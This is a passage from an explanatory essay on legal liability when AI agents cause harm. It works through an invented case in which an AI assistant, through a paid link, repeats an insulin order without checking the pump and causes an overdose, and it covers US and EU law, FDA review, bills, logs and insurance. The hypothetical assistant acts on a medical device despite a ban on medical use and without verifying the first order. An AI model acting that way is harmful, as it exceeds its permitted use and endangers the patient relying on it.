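| 7:08 | The link, which has lost contact with the app, reports to the assistant that the order failed |
| 7:09 | The assistant orders 6 units again without checking the pump's record |
| 7:10 | The link presses "confirm" again, and the pump delivers a second dose |

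The patient's blood sugar falls so low that she has a seizure and breaks her shoulder. Her damages for medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $400,000. The pump's manual warns against outside software, and the assistant's terms of service forbid medical use. Her diabetes doctor had noted in her file that the assistant was linked to the pump but said nothing about it.

### What she has to prove in the United States

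Most American injury claims come under state law, so the details vary. She could make three kinds of claim against a company:

- For a design defect, many states would require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Some would let her show instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.
- For failure to warn, she has to show that the company left out a warning about a danger it should have known about, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury.
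- For negligence, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the injury.

Courts developed the first two for physical goods and have often hesitated to apply them to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

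Her easiest case is against the link's author. The link reported a failure when it had only lost contact. A safer design, which gave each order a unique number or read the pump's history first, would have been cheap. The link also pressed a button that the pump's maker had meant for a person to press. The author sold the link for exactly this purpose, so nobody can argue that she misused it. If the author had given the code away, she would probably have to prove negligence, because strict product liability applies to commercial sellers.

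She would argue that the assistant's developer is liable because the assistant should have refused to control a pump, or at least checked the pump's record before repeating an order. The developer could reply that the supplier of a sound general-purpose component is not usually responsible for what others build with it. That defence is weaker if the developer reviewed the link and listed it in its own app store. The ban on medical use in the terms of service would help the developer less than it might expect, because in most states a company has to consider misuse it can foresee, and a refusal when she first asked for insulin would have been a much more effective warning.

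Foreseeable misuse also matters for the pump's maker, which could hardly claim surprise after years of home-built insulin systems and an FDA warning about them. She might argue that the pump should have required someone to press a button on it before it gave a second meal dose within an hour.

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the button rule would cost $500,000 to design and test, and 2,000 customers use an AI assistant with their pumps. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious overdose every year, there will be eight overdoses in four years. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million. A rule that prevented half of them would save $800,000, so leaving it out would be negligent. With only 1,000 such customers, it would save $400,000, and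 leaving it out would be reasonable. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but her lawyer would still ask how many customers the maker knew were using an assistant with their pumps, because that number affects whether leaving out the rule was reasonable.

### Why the FDA's type of review matters

A court might dismiss her claim against the pump's maker before considering any of this. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the Supreme Court treats the legal duties behind an injury claim as state requirements.

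*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) route because it was similar enough to an older product. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. The FDA examines a specific design, and the maker then needs permission for any change that affects safety. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this approval barred Riegel's claims about the design and labelling. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 on each 510(k) review.

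Lohr would probably lose the same argument today, because new pacemakers now generally need premarket approval. Insulin pumps can reach the market through either 510(k) clearance or premarket approval. Tandem's t:slim X2 is a class II device, and those usually go through 510(k), while Medtronic's MiniMed 670G went through premarket approval. The patient could sue over the design of a 510(k) pump, but a court would probably dismiss most of the same claims about a 670G.

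A patient can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes the same duty. A maker that neglected the security updates required by section 524B might face such a claim, though this is largely untested. Conversely, the maker of a class II pump could argue that the FDA's special controls are specific enough to block some claims. That argument is more plausible for the detailed 2019 pump rules than it was for Lohr's pacemaker.

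The Court reasoned in *Riegel* that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients a device has helped, while the FDA weighs both. That reasoning is fair for Abbott's pacemakers, where the repair carried its own risk. But the rule also removes pressure from the company best placed to build in a permanent dose limit. It protects only the approved device's manufacturer, so the patient could still sue the link's author and the assistant's developer. A company that obtained premarket approval for an AI agent could expect much the same protection as Medtronic, which is one reason to choose that slower route.

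### The doctor and the patient

To win against her doctor, she would need an expert to testify that a competent specialist would have warned her about the link, and she would have to persuade the jury that she would have listened. Both are difficult because the doctor didn't recommend the link. In 2022 an international group of specialists advised clinicians to support patients who choose open-source insulin systems, but those systems, unlike a general assistant, follow published dosing rules.

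The doctor would face a much higher risk of liability after suggesting the assistant or setting it up. The risk is also higher in a hospital, where a doctor grants the agent its authority and a nurse approves its larger doses. In most states, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. A doctor who then fails to pass on the warning may be the only one liable.

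The patient's own fault reduces her compensation if the defendants can prove it. They would point to the warning in the manual. If she had been driving and had hit a cyclist, she would be a defendant herself. The cyclist would have to prove that a reasonable person with diabetes would have checked her blood sugar before driving.

Suppose a jury divides the fault like this:

| Party | Share of fault | Share of the $400,000 |
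|---|---|---|
| Link's author | 45% | $180,000 |
| Assistant's developer | 20% | $80,000 |
| Pump's maker | 10% | $40,000 |
| Doctor | 5% | $20,000 |
| Patient | 20% | $80,000 |

The link's author has no insurance and can pay only $10,000. The plaintiff receives $150,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but $320,000 in a state that makes the defendants jointly liable, because there she can collect the missing $170,000 from the others. In the few states that still follow the rule of contributory negligence, such as Maryland and Virginia, her 20% share of the fault could defeat her negligence claims completely.

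### A settlement without an injury

A device maker with weak security may have to pay even if nobody is hurt. In 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million under the False Claims Act, which bars false claims for government money. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold federal agencies systems with software weaknesses between February 2016 and September 2023. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

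Illumina denied the allegations. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company said it settled to avoid more expense and uncertainty. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the government's theory.

A whistleblower brought the case, which relied on the FDA's older quality rules. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*, a law firm's analysis, argues that section 524B gives prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases, because manufacturers must now make explicit statements to the FDA about security. An agent's vendor would run a similar risk if it told a veterans' hospital that its product resisted prompt injection when its own tests showed otherwise. The government can claim triple damages under the False Claims Act. None of the money compensates patients, though the whistleblower gets a share.

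### The new European rules

In the European Union, patients with similar injuries will soon have a stronger legal position. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. A directive does not bind private companies by itself, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would rely on the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

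Which rules apply depends on when each product was sold or released, so a pump sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even though an assistant released in 2027 comes under the new ones. A software update that substantially modifies an older product can bring it under the new rules.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre, and the software's maker is liable without proof of negligence. The patient could therefore claim against both the link's author and the assistant's developer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but the link is supplied for a $5 fee, so the directive covers it.

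She has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use the product and how other products connected to it may affect it. This would help her against the pump's maker, who could foresee that some patients would connect outside software.

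Makers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect is a lack of software updates that were needed for safety and within the maker's control. If researchers in 2030 find a radio flaw in a pump sold in 2027, the maker can't escape liability just by showing that the pump was secure by the standards of 2027. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability, though a patient who ignored an available update may receive less compensation.

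The rules on evidence may matter even more for AI. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
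3. The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. This rule covers cases like hers, where it may be impossible to explain why the assistant repeated the order. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

European law also has no equivalent of *Riegel*, so official approval does not generally protect a device's maker. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular one is faulty. Lawyers may well make the same argument about an AI agent, since all copies of one version share its weaknesses.

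The directive covers products, so a claim against her doctor would still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against people who use AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's AI Act will not fill the gap soon. It requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, among other duties, and a breach of these duties could lead a court to presume a defect. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the patient could rely on the existing medical device rules. The author sold the link for delivering insulin, so it probably needed certification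 as a medical device, and a one-person company is unlikely to have obtained that.

### Who should bear the loss?

Doctors' and hospitals' groups told the FDA in October 2026 that technology companies should be responsible for generative AI devices, Vaidya reported. The American Medical Association (AMA) took a more moderate position a week later. The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and holds each to account for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It covers decisions and actions as well as failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Doctors have an interest in sharing the responsibility, and the AMA had earlier called liability a top concern for its members.

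The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to set risk-based standards for how vendors and developers evaluate their devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). A patient could then cite a vendor's failure to meet those standards as evidence of negligence.

Industry groups have mostly argued about regulation rather than who should pay. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' association, thinks existing FDA rules are enough for generative AI, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. The Consumer Technology Association asks the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates, but admits in its letter that there are few established ways to decide who should monitor these tools once they are in use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers and hospitals, wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it.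 This is a reasonable factor in judging risk, but in court it would also draw attention to the reviewer.

The FDA's August discussion paper leaves the main burden on the company that sells the device. Even if a model developer filed information with the agency, the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA also asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals, according to Arnold & Porter. The agency's answer could influence what juries expect of each.

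Members of Congress have proposed very different answers, but none is law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they use AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The protection would not apply when non-professionals use the AI, so it would not stop the patient from suing the assistant's developer.

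Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the draft as a minimum standard that states could build on. The announcement mentions civil penalties but not liability to injured people.

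Much would depend on the definition of "third party". The cyclist would clearly be one, but the patient might not be, because she herself had asked the assistant for a dose.

The *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes that developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they were careful. The bill would exempt the companies and people who deploy or use the models. A claim for a single broken shoulder would still depend on existing law, which the bill leaves in place, because the injury is not catastrophic. A bad update that overdosed thousands of patients on one night might count as catastrophic.

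Supporters of strict liability, for example in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, respond to fears about innovation by pointing out that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an assistant is worth $100 a year to each user, costs $40 to run and causes $30 of harm. A developer that pays for the harm can still make a profit at any price between $70 and $100. It would have to withdraw only if it could not charge at least $70, perhaps because a competitor beyond the reach of the courts charged $45. The argument is therefore stronger when the same rule applies to all competitors.

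In the invented case, the link's author could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost but cannot pay for the harm. Making the assistant's developer liable for the whole loss would compensate the patient, but it would give people who write later links little reason to be careful. It would be better for the developer to require insurance from anyone who connects its assistant to a medical device. The insurer would then have a reason to ask how the link handles a lost confirmation.

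### Logs, contracts and insurance

Most injury claims settle, and the amount depends largely on what the parties can prove. If only the pump's record survived, it would show two confirmed orders from the patient's phone, and she would seem to have placed both herself. The link's log would show the false report of a failure, and the assistant's log would show whether the assistant could have checked the pump's history. Giving the agent its own identity in these records would help distinguish its orders from the patient's.

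AI companies often delete customers' data after a set period, sometimes as short as 30 days, so her lawyer should immediately ask every company to preserve its logs. An American court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. Experts could rerun the same request many times. If the assistant repeated the order unchecked in 300 of 1,000 trials, she would have strong evidence of a design problem. However, the experts would need the version she used, which the developer may have retired.

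Contracts often move the loss to whoever has the least bargaining power. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion article about software that writes medical notes, describes a vendor that disclaims responsibility while the clinician reviews and signs the notes. The assistant's developer may also require the link's author to cover any claims against it, but that promise is worth little if the author is a company with only $10,000. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such promises to frontier developers.

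A contract can also limit the patient's rights. Her subscription may require private arbitration of disputes, and American courts usually enforce such clauses. Those courts are more sceptical of terms that exclude liability for injuries to consumers, and the EU directive forbids companies to exclude the liability it imposes.

A hospital or vendor with both cyber and general liability insurance could find that neither policy covers an overdose caused by an agent. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, and some general liability policies now exclude harm from generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for such harm in January 2026. Before connecting an agent to a pump, the hospital or vendor should ask its insurers in writing whether they would cover such an overdose.

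### Industrial operators

A plant's owner has a duty to take reasonable care towards its neighbours and customers, and it can't pass that duty to an AI agent. Following IEC 62443 is good evidence of care but not a complete defence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug companies supplied them at the time. A water utility that let an agent set chlorine levels without a fixed limit could likewise be held liable, even if other utilities set no limit either. Some public utilities, though, have partial immunity from lawsuits under state law.

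In the United States, injured workers usually can't sue their own employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right. They can sue outside companies, so the agent's vendor and the integrator may become the main defendants after a factory accident. American plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must review the safety of technology changes before making them, and connecting an agent to the controls would normally count as one.

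The EU directive gives rights only to people and does not cover damage to property used solely for business. If an agent's mistake burned a worker and destroyed a reactor, the worker could claim against the vendor under the directive. The owner would have to recover the cost of the reactor under its contract with the vendor, and that contract may cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees.
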